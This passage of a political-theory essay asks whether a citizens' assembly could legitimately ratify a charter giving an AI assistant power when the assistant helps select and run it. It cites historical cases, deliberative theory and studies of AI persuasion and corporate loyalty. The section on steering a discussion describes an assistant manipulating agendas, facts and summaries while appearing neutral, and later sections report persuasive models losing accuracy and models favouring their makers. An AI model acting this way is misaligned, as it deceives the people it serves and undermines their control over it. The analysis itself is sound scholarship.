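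Their method produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed on some of the most complicated ones. It also treats individual volunteers less equally than Leximin does. In the 47 cases where the comparison was possible, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, against 8% under Leximin. Like every selection algorithm, it can choose only from the people in the pool. In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that organisers have a lot of influence through the invitations and the quotas, which no change of algorithm can remove. This is one reason to want an independent convener.

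### When the beneficiary picked the representatives

Governments chose who would consent to their rule long before anyone could use AI to do it. In 1962, the Netherlands and Indonesia signed the New York Agreement on western New Guinea, a Dutch colony that Indonesia claimed. Indonesia took over the administration in 1963 and had to let the inhabitants decide by the end of 1969 whether to remain with Indonesia. The agreement made all adults eligible to take part. The United Nations representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, suggested individual voting in the towns and collective consultation in the interior, but Indonesia rejected this.

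Instead, a little over 1,000 representatives decided for a population of about 800,000. Indonesian officials controlled the selection, and UN observers saw only about a fifth of it. The representatives met in eight regional councils between 14 July and 2 August 1969, and all eight agreed unanimously to remain part of Indonesia. Ortiz Sanz reported that the administration had kept tight political control over the population throughout. The UN General Assembly took note of the result in November 1969 by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. Many West Papuans still reject the result.

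Many accounts describe soldiers and officials intimidating the representatives in the Act of Free Choice, as the process is known, so it is impossible to say what the selection would have achieved alone. The case does show that an international body may accept such a vote politically without settling whether the people consented. The unanimous vote also gave critics a reason to doubt the result. An assistant that needs only a majority could avoid unanimity by seating 57 supporters and 44 opponents, and the assembly would still have a real debate and a sizeable minority.

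The International Court of Justice considered a different kind of dependence in its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean. In 1965, Britain separated the islands from Mauritius, then its colony, and kept them when Mauritius became independent in 1968. Britain argued that the Mauritian Council of Ministers had agreed to the separation. The Court replied that an agreement between Britain and a party under British authority could not be an international agreement. It held that consent in such circumstances needs heightened scrutiny, and found that the separation was not based on a free and genuine expression of the people's will. By 13 votes to one, it concluded that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

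The Mauritian ministers were under pressure too. A British briefing note for the negotiations recommended making their premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, fear that independence depended on his agreement. But the Court's point about authority would apply even to ministers who sincerely thought they had a good bargain. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns decolonisation, not citizens' assemblies. An assembly that an assistant has shortlisted is also freer than a colonial council, because the assistant has no power over the members once they have their seats. The idea of heightened scrutiny carries over best. When the party that benefits also had authority over the people who agreed, a record of their agreement isn't enough, and someone has to examine how they came to agree.

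The case also raises the boundary problem. The Court treated the people of Mauritius as the people whose will counted. Nobody had asked the islanders, whom Britain removed between 1967 and 1973, and some of them dispute that Mauritius can speak for them.

### Assemblies that escaped their conveners

Choosing an assembly does not always mean controlling it. In 1995, Jon Elster argued that constituent assemblies, the bodies that write constitutions, often ignore the limits that their conveners set. Elster (2015) adds that conveners and the people who select delegates may try to impose their preferences, but that what happens after the assembly meets comes from the assembly itself. In practice, Elster remarks, such assemblies believe they are all-powerful once they exist. They have both a motive and an argument for this belief. The argument is that a regime that needs a new constitution has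 admitted that its old arrangements failed, so its instructions carry less weight.

The best-known example is France in 1789. Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, because the crown was close to bankruptcy and needed new taxes. On 17 June, the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly. Three days later, they swore not to separate until France had a constitution. The king ordered the three estates to meet separately, but the deputies refused, and within days he gave in and told the remaining nobles and clergy to join them. Similarly, Congress called the Philadelphia convention of 1787 solely to revise the Articles of Confederation, but the delegates wrote a new constitution and changed the rules for ratifying it.

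Several things made the French escape possible. The king had called the assembly, but local electors chose the deputies and sent them to Versailles with written lists of grievances. Dismissing the deputies would have made the crown's financial crisis worse, because on the day they took their new name they declared that the existing taxes were illegal and would continue only while the assembly sat. They met in one place, could change their own procedures, and had the support of crowds in Paris when the king could not fully rely on his troops. The representatives in West Papua had almost none of these advantages. Officials had controlled their selection, they met in eight separate places, and Indonesia already held the territory they were supposed to decide about.

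The record of escapes also makes assemblies look more independent than they are, because scholars of constitution making commonly leave out sham bodies, such as those that adopted Soviet-style constitutions. They do so because nobody involved in those bodies intended to limit the government. This is reasonable, but it removes many of the assemblies that their conveners controlled most completely. The remaining cases show that an assembly can escape its convener's control, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

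The 101 members have some of the French deputies' advantages. They meet in one place, and the charter cannot pass without their majority. But they vote on a text someone else wrote, and the assistant keeps its present role if they refuse, so they have less to bargain with. More importantly, Louis XVI lost control of deputies who wanted something different from him, while the supporters on the shortlist already agree with the convener, who doesn't need to control them once they are in the assembly.

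Such an assembly could still deny the charter a majority if the debate changed enough minds. With a twofold tilt, the average assembly starts with about 57 supporters, and the charter loses its majority if seven of them turn against it and no opponent comes to support it. With a threefold tilt, the average assembly starts with about 67 supporters, and 17 would have to turn against the charter.

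## Can deliberation give legitimacy if the AI runs part of it?

Deliberative legitimacy is the view that decisions bind because they come from free and equal reasoning among the people they bind, and not merely from a count of votes. If support rises from 40% to a majority during a debate, the result looks suspicious to anyone who thinks votes should express what people already wanted. Deliberative democrats expect people who reason together to change their minds, so they ask whether reasons caused the rise.

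Bernard Manin, a French political theorist, gave an influential statement of this view in 1987. Earlier theories had based legitimacy on the wills that individuals already have. Manin thought that people usually start a political discussion with incomplete information and conflicting wishes, and work out what they want as they go. He therefore based legitimacy on the process that forms people's wills. In his view, a legitimate law results from general deliberation and need not match what people wanted beforehand.

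The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, described an ideal form of deliberation. The participants are free and equal, and they give one another reasons. Anyone can put an issue on the agenda, propose a solution or criticise one, and nobody's wealth or power affects their chance to do so. They aim for an agreement that all can accept, and vote if they cannot reach one. An outcome is legitimate if free and equal people could have agreed to it by reasoning in this way. Cohen expects democratic politics to shape citizens' identities and interests, and counts this in its favour.

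Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with the tradition, says that agreement should come from the "unforced force of the better argument". He contrasts people who are trying to reach an understanding with people who are only trying to get a result. One kind of manipulation is to pursue a result while the others believe everyone is trying to reach an understanding. A developer would be doing this if it had its assistant steer the assembly's discussion while posing as a neutral helper. A lobbyist who argues for the charter in front of the assembly is not manipulating it in this way, because the members know why he is there.

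Cohen wants actual institutions to mirror the ideal procedure, so he is not offering hypothetical agreement as a substitute for discussion. But if a charter is legitimate whenever free and equal people could have agreed to it, as his wording seems to allow, the developer can claim that a fair assembly would have passed it anyway. That may be true, but the obvious evidence for it would be the vote of an assembly that was fair.

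A more serious difficulty is that the ideal assumes away inequalities of power. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes Cohen as saying that both his model and Habermas's do this. The commenter doubts that a real procedure can correct for these inequalities, because handicapping the stronger side makes sense only if that side is also wrong, and the discussion is supposed to find out who is wrong. This is a good reason not to handicap anyone's arguments, but a weaker reason to let a powerful party run the discussion. We can refuse a party that role without knowing whether it is right, just as a court lets a landlord argue his case as well as he can but doesn't let him keep the record of the hearing.

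### How to steer a discussion that looks fair

An assembly needs an agenda, information, facilitation and a written text. If the AI provides any of these, it can help produce a majority even when the members talk politely and take equal turns.

Equality in setting the agenda requires that members can consider any option one of them might want to propose. Suppose that by the last weekend 66 of the 101 members prefer the charter to the present arrangement and 35 do not. Suppose also that all 35 opponents and 40 of the supporters would prefer a version that lets people appeal to a human official over the charter as drafted. That version would beat the charter by 75 votes to 26, but if the agenda leaves it out, the charter passes by 66 to 35. This can happen without anyone being silenced, because members who never think of an option won't ask to discuss it.

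Participants also need the relevant facts, and roughly the same ones. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that an AI system that tailors background material to each person can leave people in the same discussion with different facts. Discussion can fix this only if someone present knows what the others have missed. If ten of the 101 members have read that the charter abolishes appeals, and the organisers seat people at random in tables of ten, about a third of the tables will have nobody who can mention it.

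Good facilitation lets people speak and be heard on roughly equal terms. A facilitator who gives every member the same number of minutes can still favour one side by choosing who speaks last, which remarks to follow up and when to move on. Software that ranks written comments has similar power. Weinberg gives the example of an online forum about a homeless shelter, where an algorithm built to keep people engaged puts an angry rant above a careful comment on the trade-offs.

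The written text should follow from what the members said, and they should be able to check that it does. Weinberg reports that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan are about one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may include them only under a heading such as "community impact". A summary like this could do even more damage during the assembly than after it. If members at four tables object to the loss of appeals and the assistant summarises their objections as "questions about implementation", each table will think it was alone in objecting, and some members may drop the point.

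Several of Weinberg's cases are hypothetical, so they show how these tools can fail but not how often they do. Weinberg also expects the tools to bring benefits, such as translation, plain-language explanations of technical documents and discussions that include tens of thousands of people. Human chairs and clerks also steer meetings, sometimes without meaning to. But unlike an ordinary clerk, the assistant works at every table at once and has a stake in the vote, at least through its developer.

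### Can an assembly reason for everyone else?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that even a perfectly run assembly should not decide for the public. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects that letting it decide asks millions of people to defer blindly to the few participants. She explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. A voter who knows nothing about pensions doesn't defer blindly to a politician who shares her values. But when an assembly splits, she has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

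Lafont argues that people make a decision their own by working out how it fits with everything else they believe, and nobody can do that for them. Thinking carefully about whom to trust is no substitute, because someone might believe that assemblies usually get things right and still have no idea whether their decisions will fit her own beliefs. A person who accepts gene editing of embryos because an assembly approved it does not know whether she has also accepted that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that life does not begin at conception.

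In the case of the 101, the public agreed beforehand to let a fairly run assembly decide. Lafont would say that this doesn't make the decision self-government. People who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they chose him freely and can change their minds later. Her objection does not show that the public's consent was defective, so someone who cares only about consent can accept everything she says and still think the vote is binding. The objection is a much bigger problem for someone who thinks legitimacy comes from reasoning, since most of the people bound by the charter did none of the reasoning.

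James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, defends the assemblies. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (Fishkin 2020) describes a 2011 poll on Japan's pensions. The share of participants who wanted to replace the state scheme with private pension funds fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% afterwards. Fishkin argues that the public need not follow such a result blindly, because the participants had an identifiable reason, which was that they did not want to carry the risk of investing for their own retirement. He adds that a government has to listen to some majority and should prefer one that has thought about the question.

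His figures also partly answer Lafont's worry about matching values. At most 29 of the original 69 points of support can have remained, so at least 58% of those who began in favour no longer were at the end. A citizen who supported the reform could infer that she would probably have changed her mind too, unless she knew something unusual about herself. She could infer almost nothing of this kind from a vote of 51 to 50 on the charter.

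Fishkin is more convincing about what a government should listen to than about what should bind people who disagree. Lafont has no objection if citizens read the assembly's reasons and find them persuasive, because they are then judging for themselves. But this depends on an honest account of the reasons. When the assistant writes the summaries, the public's account of why the assembly approved the charter comes from the system that the charter empowers.

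Other defenders rely on checks or on taking turns. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog by advocates of sortition, proposes pairing a randomly chosen chamber with an elected one so that the public can follow a proposal before it becomes law. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends the ideal of people taking turns as representatives, which Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Representing and Being Represented in Turn*. She combines this with direct democracy and online crowdsourcing. A single assembly gives very few people a turn. In a country of 40 million adults, each with sixty years of adult life, it would take about 6,600 assemblies of 101 people every year for everyone to serve once.

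Fishkin would rather involve nearly everybody. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to discuss an issue in groups of about a dozen and question competing experts. That would require hundreds of thousands of groups, so his colleagues at Stanford have built an automated moderator. They have used it in Tokyo for a discussion of solar energy. If it worked on a national scale, most people would have done some reasoning and Lafont's objection would be much weaker, but the country would depend on whoever controlled the moderator.

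### The developers' own consultations

The best-known exercises in which AI developers asked the public about rules for their systems date from 2023 and 2024:

| Exercise | Convener | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 people in the United States | Shaped a research model; bound nobody |
| Community Forum on generative AI | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Informed Meta's policies and products; bound nobody |
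| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI, through grants to ten outside teams | Different groups in each project | Produced research and prototypes; bound nobody |

Anthropic's participants proposed principles for an AI model to follow and voted on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on statements but not reply to them, so they did little of the reasoning with one another that Cohen describes. Anthropic removed duplicates and slightly reworded the principles before training a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Meta's forum was much closer to deliberation because it followed the format of a deliberative poll.

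Ovadya and colleagues rate such exercises on a scale from level 0, where the company decides alone, to level 5, where the public also controls when and how it is consulted. They put Meta's forums, and arguably Anthropic's exercise, at level 1, where the company interprets the public's advice as it wishes. To ratify a charter, an assembly would need at least level 3, where the company cannot veto the result. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public.

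Later exercises have kept the same division of power. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own rules. It changed some of the rules, but the company chose which changes to make. That same year, Washington, D.C.'s technology office instead used a platform called Deliberation.io to involve residents in public discussion.

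Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the company in such an exercise usually chooses the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible, and may leave out whatever would interfere most with its business. They also warn that an apparent consensus can hide who was excluded. The political theorist Marit Böker objects more broadly that small citizens' forums can easily serve the authorities. She argues that deliberative legitimacy requires citizens to demand a justification from those in power, and that a forum can push that demand aside.

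These criticisms would be very damaging if the companies claimed to have obtained the public's consent. A non-binding consultation can be useful as advice, but it doesn't authorise anyone to act. A problem would arise if a developer later cited one of these exercises as a mandate for giving its system more power.

### From drafting for people to speaking for them

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements in place of a human mediator. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model then generated several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Members often preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the members' views tended to move closer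 together.

The members' approval is weaker evidence of good drafting than it seems, because the system chose the statements it expected them to approve. People may approve a statement because it expresses what they agree on, or because it is vague about what divides them. Vagueness does little harm in a discussion exercise, but in a charter it can leave unclear who may appeal and to whom. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud support using such tools to discover where people might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes afterwards.

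People still had to write their own opinions and criticisms for the Habermas Machine. In 2026, several researchers tried to remove that requirement by letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, in projects such as Habermolt. The largest test so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (November 2026).

Anthis and colleagues began with simulations in which a language model played 368 invented Americans. In each discussion, five AI agents interviewed five of these people and then represented them. When the agents had to write rules for swarms of AI agents, all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. To make agreement harder, the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety such as privacy or deepfakes. Another agent, the Policy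 Writer, drafted the budget and revised it after each round.

They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its invented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets across the four priorities).

If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

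Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their person's preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. This is uncomfortable for anyone hoping that the better argument would win, although a logical style doesn't necessarily make an argument good.

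A parallel experiment with five Gemini models shows how large these effects can be. Final budgets were on average 75.0% similar to what a represented person wanted, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups where that person had no agent, a difference of about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that effect is steady across the range, an agent told to write 100 words would gain about 3.4 points over one told to write five, which is more than half the benefit of having an agent at all.

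### What 746 people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people online, with quotas to match the US population, and analysed the responses of the 746 who completed the study and passed an attention check. Each person tried three processes in random order, on topics drawn from six in AI safety:

- In Direct Discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people, while the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
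- In Pluralistic Agents, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took her place in the discussion.
- In Single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed her, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 with Direct Discussion, 6.9 with Pluralistic Agents and 6.1 with Single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between speaking for oneself and having an agent do so was not statistically significant.

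The 68% matches the effect sizes from a questionnaire that people answered after each process. The effect sizes for the direct comparison at the end imply a recovery of about 58%, and those for ratings given during the discussions imply about 40%. All these percentages use Direct Discussion as the standard. The participant was the only human in that process, and the experiment did not include a discussion among people. When asked to imagine one, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer it to agents.

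Participants' own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points in Direct Discussion and 13.9 in Pluralistic Agents. These averages measure the size of the changes, not their direction, so they do not show whether the AI pushed people towards the same conclusion. No comparison group answered twice without going through one of the processes, so some of the change may also be the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in choices about kidney patients.

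Lafont's objection applies differently to these agents. A person whose agent has interviewed her has some reason to expect it to argue for what she wants, and participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. Deferring to her agent is therefore less blind than deferring to 101 strangers. But she still has to accept a group decision that may have gone against her agent, and she did not hear the arguments that might have changed her mind. The researchers acknowledge this second problem and recommend using agents to amplify people's input rather than replace it.

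### Why feeling fairly treated is not enough

The fairness scores measure only belief in legitimacy, so a developer who cites them has not shown that an AI-run process is legitimate. Lafont remarks of a survey about citizens' assemblies that such belief cannot settle the moral question. A party that runs the process also has many ways to influence that belief.

Participants can judge the process only by what they observe. They can tell whether the discussion was polite and whether an agent repeated their opinions correctly, but they have no obvious way to notice that the order of speakers affected the budget or that somebody else's agent ran on a more influential model. In the case of the 101, the members who never heard of a charter with a right of appeal could sincerely give the process the highest rating.

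People may even like a process more because it favours them. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, participants with less cooperative agents had a stronger preference for Pluralistic Agents over Direct Discussion. In the simulations, less cooperative agents pulled the budget further towards the wishes of the person they represented. Participants may have liked having a tough representative without considering the effect on everyone else. When asked directly, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

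People who had used AI more, or who had more positive attitudes towards it, were also more satisfied with all three processes. Citizens who had relied on an assistant for years would therefore probably rate an AI-run assembly higher than citizens who had never used one would rate an identical assembly. If those ratings decided whether a charter took effect, the developer would also have a reason to train the assistant to make people feel heard, which is easier than giving them control over the agenda.

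Low scores would still deserve attention, because people who feel that another agent "steamrolled" theirs, as one participant put it, may have noticed a real fault. So may members who say that a summary misreported them. But people can complain only about the faults they notice, and someone independent of the developer would have to look for the rest.

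## How far do AI systems change people's views, including views about AI?

A single conversation with an AI system can shift people's average agreement with a policy by about ten points on a 100-point scale, although most of the shift fades within months. Researchers have measured this mainly by telling an AI model to argue for one side of an issue such as immigration or taxes. The assistant in the case of the 101 would have far more time with people than any experiment allows, but it might not be trying to persuade them. In the study closest to its situation, people discussed rules for chatbots with a chatbot.

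### Discussing chatbots with a chatbot

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Of the 65 policy proposals in the study's full list, 36 are about how chatbots should behave. A summary table in the paper gives 34, but its topics add up to only 63 proposals. One of the chatbot proposals would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. The other proposals cover US politics, including taxes, voting rules and clean energy.

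The researchers told the models only to keep their name and maker secret, and did not ask them to persuade anyone. They encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, talked about travel instead. Ten minutes with a friendly chatbot might change how people feel about chatbots whatever the subject, and this control group lets the researchers measure that effect separately.

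Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Among those who discussed policy, the average person's rating changed by 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and by 0.94 points on US politics. About 44% of people in both groups said the conversation had changed their views.

The averages exaggerate the models' influence because people do not give perfectly consistent answers. If each answer varies at random around a person's settled opinion, with a standard deviation of one point, two answers from the same person will differ by about 1.1 points on average, even if nothing has influenced her in between. The ratings changed significantly more than they did in the travel group, so the models did have an effect, but it was smaller than 1.30 points. The averages also show the size of the changes but not their direction, as with the budget changes in Anthis and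 colleagues' experiment.

To judge whether the influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the AI. The association was statistically significant for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and US politics (p = 0.02), but there was no sign of it in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues treat the association as evidence in the models' favour, since people in a deliberative poll change their minds after balanced briefing and discussion. They acknowledge that an AI could produce similar changes in a very different way.

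For the chatbot proposals, however, the comparison was with the 2023 Community Forum, convened by Meta, which makes chatbots and has an interest in the rules for them. If the forum's briefing had made chatbots seem safer than they are, a model with the same slant would have scored well. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, though it is not evidence that the forum was slanted. The six models had very similar effects, so there was no sign that one developer's model was slanted toward that developer's views. But comparing the models would not reveal a slant they all shared, such as a general bias in favor of chatbots.

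The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that people in a private chat don't have to face someone who disagrees with them. An assembly that replaced some of its discussion with AI conversations might therefore reach a similar average opinion while its members stayed as divided as before.

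### When the AI is told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest persuasion experiments. In these, 19 AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. After a conversation of about nine minutes, people's agreement with the model's position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than a control group's. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

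Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments, which many people worry will sway voters, added less than half a point. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training also made a large difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about three points. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the weaker GPT-4o.

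An ordinary update to an assistant could change how strongly it influences voters, even if the developer meant to improve something else. A small campaign group could also build its own persuasive system, so a developer might not have the only effective one.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied how conversations with an AI affected people's preferences between candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In each conversation, the AI supported one of the top two candidates, chosen at random. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

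*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a video and with campaign adverts in two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, the chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It raised support for immigrants' access to education and benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. In the second, the chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

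Differences in method may explain why these findings seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues compared their results with the usual effect of video adverts, whereas Chen and colleagues tested videos and chatbots in the same experiments. Chen and colleagues' comparison is therefore more reliable, but they used older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. People may also respond differently to arguments about candidates than to arguments about policies. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it was presented as a human or an AI. Information about a model's bias may reduce its persuasiveness more than a simple AI label does, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased.

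Chen and colleagues also point out that a campaign has to reach voters before it can persuade them. Allowing for this, they estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48–74 per person persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. The chatbot campaign would be harder to expand, because it is difficult to get large numbers of people to start a political conversation with a chatbot.

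The developer of a popular assistant would have less trouble reaching people, because they already open the assistant for other reasons. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbot services in March 2025. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them were discussing politics. These figures count all users, not just those who wanted voting advice.

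### Can skilled people match it?

If people could persuade one another as well as AI can, opponents of a charter could answer the assistant with a good campaign of their own. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, which dealt with political attitudes, the AI was more persuasive than every group. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political conversation.

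| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were free to prepare for three weeks and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by about four points.

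The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

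Whether this kind of persuasion undermines consent depends on why extra claims persuade people, which the experiments do not establish. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular person cares about. An assembly member whose brother is waiting for a disability payment might support the charter because the 30th claim was about delays in those payments. She would then have a good reason that she might otherwise have missed. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. A member who is impressed by the number of arguments, 37, but could not repeat any of them has been influenced without learning much.

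In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Participants had at most £1 at stake, so the result is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences. Both the AI and the canvassers could use only text, and the canvassers were talking to strangers. A voter's sister or union representative, speaking to her in person, might do much better.

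### Do persuasive systems stick to the truth?

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, according to an automated check that mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models more persuasive. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

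Lying does not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an honest assistant to be convincing. But a model that needs a great many claims may run out of true ones that it knows, so people reading its claims may still be misled.

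Readers were poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly people felt they had heard lies barely correlated with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less. Assembly members could therefore sincerely report that the assistant had taught them a lot about the charter, whether or not what they learned was true.

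Errors can also favour one side. In a commentary on the experiments with candidates, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models may spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful, because they have better information on some subjects than others. An assistant could have detailed information about the official case for a charter but only a vague outline of its critics' arguments.

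### How quickly the effects fade

People gradually return towards their earlier opinions. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57% remained after five weeks, about the same share as for the teacher's video.

The longest follow-up found the weakest lasting effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

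An assistant that people use every day could keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose one conversation a month adds five points of support and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the following month. If the conversations continue, the total levels off at 5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which the experiments did not test. People might get bored of the same case, or they might remember it better each time.

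Even a brief effect could decide the vote, because people vote on a particular day. If an assistant persuades voters in the final week and most of them have changed their minds back a year later, its developer will still hold a power that the public no longer wants it to have.

### Do AI systems favour the companies that made them?

The persuasion experiments show what a model can do when it is told which side to take. An assistant might also favour its maker without being told to. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for this by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company, and had other AI models score how favourable the answers were.

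A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder than others and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this model to the scores:

score = overall average + effects of the model, story, judge and question + θ × own + error

Here, "own" is ½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it is about another company. The number θ, which they call partiality, measures how much extra favour a company's models show it. A value of 1 would mean the models were as positive as possible about their maker and as negative as possible about every other company.

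| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from the first four companies favoured their makers, but there was no good evidence that models from the other three did. In one of the most extreme examples, a DeepSeek model was given an article reporting OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly taken its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered no and mentioned that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over data. That answer may be fair. The scores measure how favourable an answer is, not how accurate, so they cannot show whether a company's own models are too favourable to it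 or its rivals' models are too harsh.

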